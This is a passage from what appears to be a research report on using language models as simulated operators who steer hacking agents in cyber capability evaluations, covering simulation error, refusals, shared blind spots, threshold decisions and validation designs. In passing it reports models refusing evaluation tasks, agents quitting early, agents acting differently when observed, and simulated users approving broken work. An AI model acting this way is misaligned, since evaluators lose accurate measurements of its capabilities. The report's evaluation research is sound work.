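Noisy sorting would therefore account for about 13 of the 31 points by which people beat the simulation on the hardest tasks, but for none of the 21-point gap at the 60% level. It would also inflate the calibration error. Comparing the same simulated customer with new runs of itself would give an average error of at least 6 or 7 points across all six levels, so only part of the 15.1-point calibration error reflects a difference between models and people.

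The team's own follow-up supports this. The researchers reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 changed level. They concluded that a task's difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the assumptions above, about 11 tasks would be expected to change level in a rerun with the original prompt, so the follow-up doesn't show that the new instruction affected difficulty.

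The Sim2Real study largely avoids the problem because it sorts tasks by their average success rate across all the simulators, a much steadier measure than a rate from five runs. With this method, GPT-4o's calibration error as a customer was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 between groups of people. The studies also used different agents and task sets, which may partly explain the lower figure.

The remaining gap on the hardest tasks may be real. A simulated customer could misread an instruction the same way every time, while people who read it differently would sometimes succeed. But the team had only three tasks at each level, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of this gap. There is stronger evidence that simulated customers make tasks too easy on average, because the larger study found this with many models over 165 tasks.

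### Simulators built to behave like people

Most simulated users are ordinary chat models trained to be helpful and clear. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this training makes them bad at playing users, and that better assistants make worse simulators. Their alternative, UserLM, is trained on real conversations to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In simulated conversations about coding and mathematics, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user.

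A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. In the Sim2Real study, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialized models than with human users. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role. UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Its overall index was 62.0, lower than that of many ordinary chat models.

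RealUserSim uses real conversations to produce detailed descriptions of how particular people behave, then gives these descriptions to an ordinary model. It was developed because models tend to exaggerate when they follow behavioral instructions that a person wrote, and how they exaggerate varies from model to model.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared both approaches with its own, CUE, which learns a numerical representation of a person's style and turns it into written instructions. It reused 483 human sessions from the Sim2Real study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each simulator's success rate was from that figure. Where the table gives a range, it covers two tests, one that imitated particular participants and one that drew personas from a wider population.

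| Simulator | Llama 3.1 8B as customer | GPT-5.4 Mini as customer | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as customer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary benchmark prompt | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| RealUserSim | 35–43 | 5–11 | 31–32 |
| CUE | 32–35 | 9–10 | 12 |

UserLM, a complete model that doesn't need one of these three, was 39 points off. RealUserSim had the smallest error in the table with GPT-5.4 Mini but was worse than the ordinary prompt with the other two models. CUE helped only with Gemini. No method reliably improved the success rate, so an evaluator couldn't choose one in advance and assume it would work with a new model.

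Simulated customers can also sound human and still produce different outcomes from people. With GPT-5.4 Mini, an automated judge had the most trouble telling people from customers created by PPol, another way of generating personas. But PPol's success rate was 22 points away from the rate with people, compared with 9 points for the ordinary prompt, whose customers the judge could almost always identify as simulated. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make a simulated customer more lifelike while changing how difficult or cooperative it is.

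Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report more success with a small simulator trained on human conversations, on what users said they were thinking, and on 13 kinds of awkward behavior. In one of these, the user judges the agent by a requirement they never state. The simulator's calibration error on τ-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people. So training for difficult behavior can work, even though prompting for it failed in Sim2Real.

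Phan and colleagues also found that the newest general-purpose models still make the benchmark too easy when they play the customer. An agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customer, compared with 63.6% with people. However, the Sim2Real study obtained the same human figure with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from that study, some of the 19- to 21-point gap may come from the newer agent being better, and a simulator that gave GPT-5.5 a 63.6% success rate might be harder to deal with than real people.

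Developers could try to avoid human sessions by scoring how realistic a simulator's messages look. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, had two graduate students rate messages for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of simulator quality catch serious faults. They introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as changing the user's goal or making the user stop too early, and applied measures adapted from VISTA and two other studies. Each set of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected when the simulated user favored one agent over others, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

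Zhou and colleagues' own measures caught all ten faults, but the team had chosen the faults itself. The faults that other measures missed would matter in a cyber evaluation. An operator who approves everything could let an agent continue after a false claim of success, and a high realism score wouldn't rule this out.

### Simulated patients and people seeking medical advice

Customers mainly tell an agent what they want, but a novice attacker also has to recognize good advice and act on it, so a study of medical advice is a useful comparison. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios to work through. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked.

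When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use the models. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results didn't predict how people would fail.

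The models had the necessary knowledge, but much of it was lost in conversations with people, and less was lost with simulated patients. A simulated novice attacker could have the same advantage over a real one. The comparison is less useful for an agent that runs its own commands, because its success doesn't depend on whether a person understands and remembers its advice.

### What carries over to cyber operators

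The customers in these studies were ordinary people following a script. But some of the findings depend only on a model standing in for a person, so evaluators should expect them with hacking agents too. The choice of operator model can change the score by several points. A simulator that suits one group of people can be wrong for another. Instructions that make an operator's messages more realistic can make the success rate less accurate, so the success rate needs its own comparison with people.

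The size and direction of the error found with simulated customers don't carry over to simulated operators. A customer-service agent needs details from the customer to finish its task, so a vague or mistaken customer can directly cause a failure. A hacking agent has its goal from the start, so if its operator says little, it can continue alone and will often succeed anyway. An unusually clear and talkative simulated operator may therefore help the agent less than a similar simulated customer would.

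The comparison is even weaker for expert operators. The script gave the people and the models the same information, and neither needed to know anything else about the task. An experienced penetration tester has knowledge that no script contains, and a simulated operator can't make up for lacking it by being cooperative. The customer studies found mostly inflated scores, but simulating expert operators could produce scores that are too low.

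## How a simulated operator shifts the capability estimate

A simulated operator adds its own computation to a session, along with a second opinion on the agent's plan and possibly private notes. Comparing the steered score with an autonomous one shows only the combined effect of these additions. To separate their effects, an evaluator can run the same tasks under five conditions. The success rates in this example are invented.

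| Condition | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---:|---|
| Agent alone, standard budget | 40% | |
| Agent alone, with the tokens and attempts of a simulated session | 48% | 8 points from computation |
| Simulated operator without private notes | 52% | 4 points from unaided guidance |
| Simulated operator with private notes | 70% | 18 points from the notes |
| Human operators | 58% | 12 points below the simulated operator with notes |

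An evaluator who compared only 70% with 40% would report a gain of 30 points. More than half of that gain comes from the notes, and another 8 points come from computation that the agent could have used by itself. The simulation error is +12 points (70 − 58). The steering gain is only 10 points (58 − 48), because its definition holds the budget constant, which makes 48% the right baseline for the human sessions.

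Whether the simulated operator scores above or below the human operators depends on the notes. Without them, the same operator model scores 6 points below the humans. An evaluator could adjust the notes until the average matched the human operators' 58%, but the averages can match even when the simulated operator scores too high on some tasks and too low on others, as happened with simulated customers.

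The shares also depend on the order in which the evaluator adds the causes. Suppose the operator with notes would bring the agent to 66% on the standard budget. Extra computation then adds only 4 points, half as much as before, because an agent told where to look wastes less of its budget. The operator and its notes account for 26 points if added first and 22 if added second. Neither order is more correct, so publishing the success rates is safer than publishing only the shares. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the gains of multi-agent systems in a similar way and describes the split as an accounting identity, not a causal finding.

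Detecting a small effect of guidance also takes many runs. With 200 runs per condition, the difference between success rates of 48% and 52% has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the apparent effect could easily be chance. Reducing the error to 2 points could take 1,250 runs per condition. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, so each simulated condition would cost $12,500 or more.

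### What computation can do without an operator

AISI's article on its joint work with Irregular reports that success on cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. It illustrates this with a model that has a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. An operator model that reads all of the agent's output could easily double the tokens used in a session, and at that rate the agent alone would gain about 5 points from the same increase. Gaining the 8 points in the example would take nearly three times the tokens.

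There is no obvious token budget at which to stop. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten models on AISI's 71 CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the institute's 32-step range on less than 30 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the agent can do alone. An evaluator who gives the agent a small budget and then adds an operator with a large one may credit the operator with ability the agent already had.

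The number of attempts and the feedback on them also affect the estimate. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Scores rose by 25.2 points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it. An operator that knows the solution gives similar feedback whenever it writes "not quite", so the agent working alone should get the same feedback. In a CTF task, the flag check usually provides it already.

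Outside security, the benefit of a second model has often disappeared when a single model was given the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed 14 pairings of models and benchmarks in which models answered questions alone or after a debate. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five debating copies were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine studies, multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage vanished or reversed when the systems were compared with repeated sampling instead.

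Exact matching is rarely possible, since systems differ in tokens, cost, running time, attempts and tool use. *PACE* sensibly lets an evaluator credit guidance with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of each matched resource. A baseline that used no more is enough to rule a gain out. So if the budgets can't be equal, the agent working alone should get the larger one.

Extra attempts may help less against a real target. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize actions that would set off alerts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as an account lockout after several failed logins. On resettable tasks, they raised an older open model's success rate by more than 40% in relative terms,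 using eight hours of GPU time and no outside help. The second kind of target allows fewer retries, so the computation step would probably shrink, and an operator's judgment about what to try first could matter more.

### When the guiding model is part of the scaffold

An operator without notes usually sees only what the agent can see. *PACE* proves that messages between models can't add information about the answer if every model already has all the relevant evidence. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, similarly argue that a message summarizes what its sender knows, so it can lose information but can't create it. They compared single models with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, the single models matched or outperformed the multi-agent designs at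 every token budget except the smallest.

These arguments apply to a model that makes good use of all the information it has. An agent with thousands of lines of scan results may overlook the line that matters, and a second model with less text in its context could point it out. An operator model from another developer may also supply facts the agent lacks, which would count as new information. Unaided guidance can therefore help, but there's no reason to expect a large effect.

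ARTEMIS, the scaffold from the university network test, shows how hard it is to distinguish a simulated operator from a scaffold. Its supervisor model keeps a to-do list, writes each sub-agent's instructions and reads the logs. Another component checks the findings before submission. With GPT-5 in every role, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 on the study's scale, which gives more points for difficult and serious findings. GPT-5 scored 38.6 in Codex, a coding agent, and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold.

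Lin and colleagues attribute these differences to the scaffold, which is reasonable, but the scaffolds differed in more than supervision. ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted, while Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Some of ARTEMIS's lead may come from working longer. On the shorter CTF tasks in Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

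The supervisor sends goals and corrections, as an operator does, but whether to call it an operator should depend on what the score is for. If an attacker could run the same arrangement with no person involved and no inside information, the guiding model can be treated as part of the scaffold, and the result as an autonomous score for a larger system. The 52% in the example is therefore an autonomous score, but the 70% isn't, because no attacker would have the notes. A guiding model is a simulated operator in the full sense only when the evaluator limits its knowledge, attention and access to match those of a particular group of people.

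The test that gave ARTEMIS five levels of hints about four missed vulnerabilities also provides some direct evidence about notes. ARTEMIS found three of the four with the fullest hints, two with medium hints, two with slight hints, none with general information and one with only the name of the machine. More information helped overall but not at every step, though some of the unevenness is probably luck because there was only one attempt per level. Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge from their own tests because it makes the model's contribution harder to tell apart, and private notes cause the same problem.

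### Where the errors come from

Nobody appears to have measured any of the following effects for a simulated operator in a hacking test. The evidence comes from human operators, agents working alone, or other fields.

| Cause | Likely effect on the score | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The notes give the agent the answer | Too high | Hints helped hacking agents; leaks are documented in other fields |
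| The operator never tires | Too high | Seen in coding tests; effect on success only plausible |
| The operator shares the agent's blind spots | Too low | Models' errors are correlated outside security; effect on steering only plausible |
| The operator refuses | Too low | Seen in hacking agents and in simulated users |
| The operator misleads a strong agent | Too low | Harmful advice measured outside security |
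| The operator stops early | Too low | Seen in hacking agents; only plausible for operators |
| The operator can't fix the environment | Too low | People's fixes helped in hacking tests |

A simulated operator doesn't tire, so it might catch a clue in a hacking agent's output that a tired human tester would miss. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with a simulated user that could search the agent's files. In one of the longest sessions, the user sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the work, which is more checking than all but a few people would do. But closer attention doesn't always raise the score. Four of the five coding agents did worse with this demanding user than with a plainer one, partly because the demanding user revealed its requirements gradually.

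If the agent doesn't recognize a weakness, a copy of the same model acting as operator probably won't either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or base architecture. That paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models also make more similar errors. Using another company's model as the operator may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

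An operator that is a copy of the agent's model can still help when the agent has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct a mistake in their own output but correct the same mistake when it comes from elsewhere. The operator reads the agent's work as someone else's, so it could notice that the agent is repeating a failed command. It couldn't supply a technique the model doesn't know, as a human expert sometimes can. Shared blind spots are therefore most likely to make a score too low when the operator stands in for an expert.

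Two of the scaffolds in the ARTEMIS study refused the task and found nothing, although the same underlying models carried it out when run in ARTEMIS. Phan and colleagues report that refusals also affected Claude Opus 5's results when it simulated a user in a persuasion test. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, Claude Opus 5 completed the trials for choosing a user model, but the provider's interface rejected the researchers' requests in later experiments, so they had to drop the model. An evaluator who plans to keep one operator model for several years could have the same problem. Excluding the refused sessions wouldn't solve it, because the model may refuse most often on the most dangerous tasks, which would leave an unrepresentative sample.

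**Bad advice.** Advice can rescue a failing session or ruin one that would have succeeded. Let c be the chance of a rescue, d the chance of ruin, and p the agent's success rate alone. If c and d are constant, then

change in success rate = (1 − p) × c − p × d

which is negative whenever p is greater than c / (c + d). This adapts a result that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives for models that influence one another's answers. Suppose c is 20% and d is 10%. An agent that solves 40% of tasks alone gains 8 points, while one that solves 85% loses 5.5. The operator has the same skill in both cases, but the stronger agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to ruin. Tran and Kiela cite work in which the benefits of multi-agent systems shrink or reverse as the base model improves. A strong agent may also be better at ignoring bad advice, in which case d would be smaller and the loss might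 never appear.

**Early stopping.** The short Codex and CyAgent runs show that agents stop with much of their time unused. An operator model could also stop too early, which would lower the score. But if the agent tends to quit, an operator that writes only "keep going" may raise the score without contributing any ideas. Using a stock "continue" message in the matched baseline keeps this effect out of the guidance step.

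A simulated operator may be unable to take actions that a person could. In the university test, 80% of the professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, missed it in its main runs. A person steering ARTEMIS could have described the screen to it or clicked through the interface, but a simulated operator with only the agent's text log could do neither. As in the pair-hacking test, the difference would come from access rather than judgment. But ARTEMIS also broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't open its page.

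### Changes in the ranking of agents

If the simulation error were the same for every agent, it would leave their ranking unchanged. For two agents A and B,

simulated difference = human difference + (error for A − error for B)

so any difference between the errors passes straight into the comparison. The arithmetic of bad advice shows how this can happen. With the values used above, the simulated operator narrows a 45-point gap between two agents to 31.5 points. *Lost in Simulation* can't show whether errors differ between weak and strong agents, because it tested only one.

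Changing from autonomous to user-driven tasks can also change how agents rank. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.3% and came last of five agents when it had the full instructions and worked alone. When simulated users revealed the requirements bit by bit, it scored 18.8% and came third, mainly because the others fell further. It led the fourth agent by only 1.5 points, about one task out of 75, so the exact order is uncertain. The experiment also had no human users, so it can't show whether people would have produced the same ranking. The change in ranking may not carry over to hacking agents, which don't have to discover their goal.

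A simulated operator may also treat agents unequally. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work, both scores and rankings shifted. Without such instructions, a simulated user doesn't seem to automatically favor an agent that runs on the same model. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), Claude had the highest acceptance rate of four assistants whichever of three models played the user, and its rate was lowest when Claude played the user. This is reassuring about favoritism, but not about the separate problem of blind spots shared by the agent and the user.

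#### User drift

A simulated operator's traits can change with the agent under test, whereas a real tester's experience doesn't depend on which agent they are assigned. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this change "user drift" in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A description such as "a penetration tester" leaves most of a person's traits open, and a language model fills them in from the rest of the conversation. With the same instructions, the model may write like a veteran if the agent writes dense technical reports, or like a beginner if the agent explains every term.

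Suppose agents A and B each solve 60% of tasks with an expert operator and 40% with a novice. The operator description doesn't specify expertise, and the model simulating the operator happens to act as an expert in 75% of sessions with A and 25% of sessions with B.

score for A = 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

score for B = 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%

The evaluator sees a 10-point difference between two equally capable agents. If the drift were in the opposite direction, it could hide a real difference. More runs wouldn't correct this, because the two agents are effectively working with different groups of operators.

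To detect drift, Lin, Yun and colleagues ask the simulated person about something the session couldn't have changed, such as their race or political party. In a cyber evaluation, the question could be how many years the operator has worked in security. The evaluator asks it at the end of each session and compares the answers for the two agents:

distance = ½ × Σ |share giving an answer with A − share giving it with B|

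A distance of 0 means identical answers, and 1 means no overlap. In the example, asking whether the operator is an expert would give a distance of 0.5. Small samples produce a distance above 0 by chance, so the evaluator also needs to know the distance between two batches of sessions with the same agent.

Lin, Yun and colleagues found drift in several families of models. Their experiments covered opinion surveys, and conversations in which an assistant was told to be positive or negative about a book or film. Adding details to the simulated person's description often reduced the drift, but not for every model. In the survey experiments, general details such as region and income increased it at first for several models, while answers to questions closely related to the experiment reduced it. For a simulated operator, specifying the person's experience with particular kinds of target, their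 patience and their habits with AI tools would probably help more than specifying their age or home town.

But a fixed description can contain the wrong traits. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced another fault by turning a user's dissatisfaction with the original agent into a permanent trait, so the simulated user stayed critical even when a new agent met every requirement. An evaluator who bases an operator on people's sessions with last year's agent could introduce the same fault by accident.

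### What the error means for a capability threshold

AI companies publish frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. According to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the cyber thresholds mostly concern whether a model greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out complete attacks without people. The frameworks generally don't set thresholds for how much a model helps highly skilled attackers, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm.

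For attacks without people, the relevant scores in the invented example are the agent's 48% alone and the 52% with an operator that needs no notes, since an attacker could build that system too. Measuring help to non-experts would require novices as the human operators, as well as a score for novices working without the model. An evaluator can't answer either question with a simulated expert that has the solution. The score with professional testers is most relevant to the skilled attackers whom the frameworks largely leave out.

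Suppose a company's rule requires extra safeguards when professionals can bring the agent to 60%. The human figure is 58%, but the simulated operator with notes gives 70%, so the company would add safeguards that its rule doesn't require. That could delay a release or keep a useful tool from defenders. If the threshold were 55% instead, and the company relied on the simulated operator without notes, which gives 52%, it would release the model without safeguards that its rule does require. The second mistake can expose other people to attacks, so a company may reasonably prefer to risk the first, but it still needs to know whether its simulation overestimates or underestimates the human figure.

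A simulated operator given notes on the full solution doesn't necessarily set an upper bound on what people could achieve, even though no real attacker would know as much. It may refuse, mislead the agent or lack access that a person would have, and a human expert may find a route that the notes don't mention. A simulated operator without notes could also do better than the people it represents, particularly if they are novices, because it follows the agent's work closely and gives clear advice. Its result is therefore not necessarily a lower bound.

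A simulated operator's score can set a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. If an attacker could run the same system without private notes, a 52% success rate shows that at least about that rate is achievable on those tasks, allowing for chance. The best attackers may do better, and a particular group of human operators may do worse. A high enough score can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold for autonomous attacks, but a low score doesn't rule it out. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing threshold decisions on several evaluations and other evidence, because a single result is unlikely to be conclusive.

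## How to test a simulated operator against human sessions

Cyber evaluations have no established procedure for comparing a simulated operator with human sessions, but a workable design can draw on randomized trials with people and on tests of simulated users in other fields.

A test of a simulated operator should start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "On tasks that involve breaking into a small network, this agent's success rate with the simulated operator is within 10 percentage points of its rate with professional testers." The study can support the claim only for the agent, type of task, population and margin it specifies.

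### The steps of the study

1. **Define the human population.** The evaluator decides who qualifies, for instance working penetration testers who have already used a coding agent. Actual attackers won't sign up. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run randomized trials of how much AI helps people. They point out that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers have different motives and constraints.
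2. **Write fresh tasks.** If a solution is online, the operator model may have learned it in training, while a human operator probably hasn't. The agent should sometimes fail these tasks alone and sometimes solve them, because otherwise no operator can make much difference.
3. **Fix the agent and its limits.** The model version, scaffold, tools, token budget and time limit stay the same throughout, and so do the simulator's model and instructions.
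4. **Give people and the simulator the same information.** They see the same screen and notes, can take the same actions and have the same limit on messages.
5. **Set aside some tasks and some operators.** The team can adjust the simulator using one set of human sessions, but the final test needs people and tasks that played no part in this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* makes the same recommendation for simulated customers.
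6. **Randomize.** Chance decides which operator gets which task, and in what order. Human and simulated sessions should run in the same weeks, so that an unannounced change to the agent affects both.
7. **Write down the analysis in advance.** This includes the margin and the treatment of refusals, crashes and people who drop out.

The evaluator should also run every task with an operator that sends only the stock "continue" message. If this operator passes a test, the test is too easy.

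### Why nobody can attempt a task twice

Someone who has steered an agent through a task knows where the weakness was, and resetting the target machine doesn't make her forget it. The study therefore has to pair sessions by task, with each person attempting a task only once. Comparing two agents takes a little more planning:

| | Tasks 1–20 | Tasks 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator group 1 | Agent A | Agent B |
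| Operator group 2 | Agent B | Agent A |

Both agents attempt all 40 tasks with human operators, and no operator sees a task twice. If one group of operators happens to be more skilled, both agents benefit about equally. Operators will still get better at steering in general as the study goes on, but the simulator won't. A warm-up task outside the study reduces this effect, and randomizing the task order stops it from favoring particular tasks.

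### Messages, decisions, outcomes and rankings

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated search users, notes that what a simulator must get right depends on its purpose. A company choosing between two agents needs the correct ranking, while one comparing an agent with a safety threshold needs the correct success rate. The evaluator should test ranking and success rate separately, because a simulator can pass one test and fail the other.

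*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) tested simulated messages by showing 360 people a user's history and two possible replies, one real and one written by a model, and asking which was real. The simulator passes if the judges do no better than chance. Security professionals could judge operators' messages in the same way.

Timing is harder to judge because people disagree about it. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators marked where someone should have stepped in during a coding agent's 56-action run. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One run is weak evidence, but a simulator should fail on timing only if it differs from people by more than they differ from one another.

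To test the simulator's decisions, the evaluator stops a recorded human session at several points, shows the simulator the log so far and asks whether it would say nothing, approve, give a hint, correct the agent or stop. The points must include moments when the human operator stayed silent.

Simple agreement with human sessions can be a misleading measure of a simulated operator. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with a web-browsing agent, then tested whether models could predict when a person would intervene. Because people rarely intervened, a rule that always predicts "no intervention" was right at 85.3% of the steps, but it scored zero for timing on a scale from 0 to 1. A fine-tuned model was also right at 85.3% of the steps and scored 0.303 for timing. Claude 4 Sonnet was right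 at only 68.1% of the steps but scored 0.293 for timing. A simulator's results should therefore be reported separately for steps where the person intervened and steps where they did not.

The main outcome is whether the agent solves the task, but recording only that discards much of the information in an expensive human session. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several key points in a procedure. On a cyber range, these could be the machines the agent has to reach. Suppose human operators get the agent past the first machine in 80% of sessions and to the final goal in 40%, while the simulator manages 55% and 40%. The final success rates match, but the simulator is worse at getting the agent past the first machine and better at helping it finish from there. On tasks with a harder first stage, the agent would probably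 succeed less often with the simulator than with human operators.

**Rankings.** These invented results show why a correct ranking and a correct success rate are different things:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human operators | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Simulator 1 | 65% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Simulator 2 | 62% | 60% | 58% | 60% |

Simulator 1 ranks the agents correctly but overstates every score by 15 points. Simulator 2 has the right average and the wrong ranking.

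Correlations can hide errors like Simulator 1's. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people in 909 conversations about mathematics problems and writing tasks. In the mathematics conversations, describing each person's habits to the simulator raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the AI tutors from 0.61 to 0.77. A higher rank correlation is useful for choosing a tutor, but a simulator that rated every tutor two points too high could still have a perfect rank correlation.

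Realistic messages don't guarantee a correct ranking either. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions with coding agents. Their simulator works from a model of what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. They compared it with the simulator from an earlier benchmark, SWE-Together. That simulator decides when to send the user's original messages. A language model rated how closely each simulator's replies resembled the real ones and gave them similar scores, 53.2 and 51.3 out of 100.

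The team then replayed the sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to avoid whatever the real user had objected to and one told to repeat it. A good simulator should score the first version higher. With the *SWE-WhatIf* simulator, the first version won 66.3% of comparisons, significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. With the SWE-Together simulator it won 55.6%, which could easily be chance. When the agent departed from the recorded session, none of the old messages fitted, so the SWE-Together simulator mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue. The team compared each simulator with chance but not with the other, so the gap between them is less certain than it looks.

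An evaluator could run the same test on a hacking agent by telling one version of the agent to repeat the mistakes that human operators corrected. The test needs no new human sessions and would expose a simulated operator that approves everything.

When a ranking covers only a few agents, switching one pair can also change its agreement score substantially. Kim and colleagues ranked five coding agents, and their ranking had an agreement of 0.80 with one based on real users' sessions, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's. The difference is one pair of agents out of ten, since 0.80 means that one pair was in the wrong order and 0.60 means that two were.

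### Restarting from the moment a person stepped in

The decision test can show that a simulator would have given different advice, but replay can help show whether the difference matters. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) describe a system that saves the whole state of a customer-service session (the conversation, the agent, its tools and the random seed) before each user message. It can then reload that state and continue the session with a different message. They use it to look for failures, so they choose messages unlike the original. To validate a simulated operator, the evaluator would use the simulator's message instead.

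The agent's work varies from run to run, so each message needs several restarts. Suppose an evaluator saves the state before each of 50 human interventions. From each saved state, the evaluator restarts the agent five times with each of three messages, and the agent works alone after receiving the message.

| Message at the saved point | Agent goes on to succeed |
|---|---:|
| Stock "continue" | 30% |
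| The simulator's message | 45% |
| The human operator's message | 60% |

In this invented case, the simulator's advice helped half as much as the human's. Without the stock message, the evaluator couldn't tell how much the agent would have recovered by itself. The evaluator also has to replay the human's message, because comparing the simulator's restarts with the original session would mix the effect of the advice with the effect of restarting.

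*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar control to test whether models can repair failed runs in a simulated back office. A model picks one step of the run and replaces the agent's action. Its score is the success rate afterwards minus the rate when the original action is replayed. The best of 13 models gained 51.3 points, but with only 62 failed runs, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Replaying saved moments takes few resources, but a few dozen are too few to choose between similar simulators.

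Replay also depends on restoring the state accurately. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this on 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always behaved like one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the random number generator's current position, and adding it removed every difference. The evaluator should therefore compare restored copies with the original run as well as with each other, and decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable. None of these differences changed the final grade, but the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, which might have reacted to them differently.

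Hacking sessions may be harder to restore than most. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saves files and the transcript but not running programs or open tool sessions. A hacking agent may depend on an open connection or a logged-in account, and if the restored state lacks these, even excellent advice could fail.

Replay has two problems even when the session is restored perfectly. First, the evaluator chooses when the simulator speaks, whereas in a live session the simulator would have to notice for itself that something was wrong. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a run it knew had failed but the worst of five at stepping in during a run, and it scored 14.5 points lower live on the same runs. Second, replay starts from situations that a human operator helped create. A simulator in charge from the beginning might never have reached them, and its errors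 could build up over many messages. When Kim and colleagues had their simulator write three replies in a row, its similarity score fell from 53.2 to 44.9. Replay can help explain a simulation error, but evaluators need complete sessions to measure one.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

In a hypothetical study with 40 pairs of sessions, the human and simulated sessions had the same result in 28 pairs. Only the simulated session succeeded in 8 pairs, and only the human one succeeded in 4. The estimated simulation error is (8 − 4) / 40, or 10 percentage points.

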